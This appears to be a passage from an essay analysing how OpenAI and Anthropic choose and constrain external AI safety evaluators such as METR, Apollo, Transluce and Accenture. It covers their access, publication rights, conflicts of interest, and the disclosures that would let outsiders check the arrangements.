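The letter's standard is access equal to that of highly privileged employees, with exceptions only for customers' and other third parties' sensitive data. METR's access at Anthropic comes close, although Anthropic also withholds legally privileged information and model architecture. The access OpenAI gives its assessors is much further from this standard. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information when sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or exposes intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but an assessor who hasn't seen a document can't easily judge why it was withheld.

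Charnock and colleagues recommend a stricter rule. The developer would give evaluators whatever they request unless it had a specific reason to refuse, and it would tell them that reason. Evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least once a quarter. The developer would publish its response, and a named senior employee would be responsible for it. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the developer's board or another oversight body.

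Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement, and METR's position at Anthropic most resembles this proposal. Apollo's two reports in four months would be frequent enough, but its work has a fixed end, as does Transluce's first assessment. A fixed term makes each evaluator think about renewal, but an ongoing arrangement that the developer can cancel at any time would be no better.

Charnock and colleagues also suggest cooling-off periods to stop evaluators from taking secrets to a rival. Companies and evaluators would need to word these carefully. If the contract barred an evaluator's staff only from working for competitors, the developer under assessment would become their most likely next employer among the leading companies, which would worsen the conflict over future jobs. A ban on joining any frontier developer for a year would avoid this but might put good people off.

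OpenAI's rules on publication have loosened over the year. The November 2025 contracts required OpenAI's written approval to publish, and the summer monitoring pilot produced only a public summary. Apollo can now publish its conclusions and explain how redactions affect its report, and OpenAI cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce's terms are more restrictive, because it can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

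Apollo Research has a recusal policy and refuses work that would misrepresent its results. Both practices protect readers from some biased testers, but neither is relevant to why OpenAI chose Apollo.

The same is true of the stricter proposals. The letter describes the kind of evaluator companies should rely on but doesn't specify who should choose them. A developer could satisfy all five of the letter's conditions with evaluators it picked because it expected them to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedded assessments will make it seem normal for companies to set the terms of their own evaluation.

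The letter's signatories show how much power the companies have. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed it in a personal capacity in September, and by November Transluce had accepted six weeks of limited access. Few evaluators can insist on ideal terms when the alternative is no access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also signed, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

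### What the choices reveal

Both companies invited METR back after it had found flaws in their systems, which is mild evidence against opinion shopping. Suppose a neutral developer would invite back such an evaluator 90% of the time, and one shopping for lenient reviewers would do so 60% of the time. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a company was shopping should then lower that to 40%. The gap is small because dropping METR in the autumn of 2026, with so many people watching, would have embarrassed either company.

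The make-up test is useless here because nobody outside OpenAI knows the candidate pool. The choice of four respected organisations would look the same whether OpenAI had run an open competition or contacted only organisations it already knew.

Outsiders know that Anthropic chose an evaluator with a large commercial interest in its products, and that OpenAI gave its assessors less access than Altman had promised, but neither fact proves that the company wanted a favourable finding. Anthropic may have chosen Accenture because few other firms could hire enough people quickly, and OpenAI may be afraid of leaks. In OpenAI's case, the assessors' narrow tasks are a more pressing concern than who the assessors are, because even a strict evaluator can't report a problem in a part of the company it never examines.

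### The disclosures that would settle most of it

Three short statements from each company would turn most of the unknown answers into ones that outsiders could check.

The most useful disclosure would cover the selection: who made the decision, how many organisations the company approached, how many declined or withdrew, and how many of those objected to the terms on access or publication. It need not name anyone. If, for example, it showed that five of the ten organisations Anthropic approached had refused because of the company's right to approve reports, readers would know that the contract terms had reduced the number of candidates before anyone made a choice.

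Each company should also state what it pays every evaluator and what other business they do together. Broad bands would be enough, such as less than 5%, 5% to 20%, or more than 20% of the evaluator's income. The statement on Accenture should compare the income Accenture expects from selling and installing Claude with its income from evaluating Claude, and show whether the same executives are responsible for both. The evaluators could confirm the figures, which would make it riskier for a company to misstate them.

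Finally, both companies should disclose the contract clauses that cover publication and termination. Readers need to know who can stop the work, for what reasons and with how much notice, and whether the evaluator may still publish what it has found by then. These clauses contain little that would help a rival build a better model, so security is a poor reason to keep them secret. If an evaluator could publish after an early dismissal, the developer would gain much less by ending the work because of unfavorable findings.
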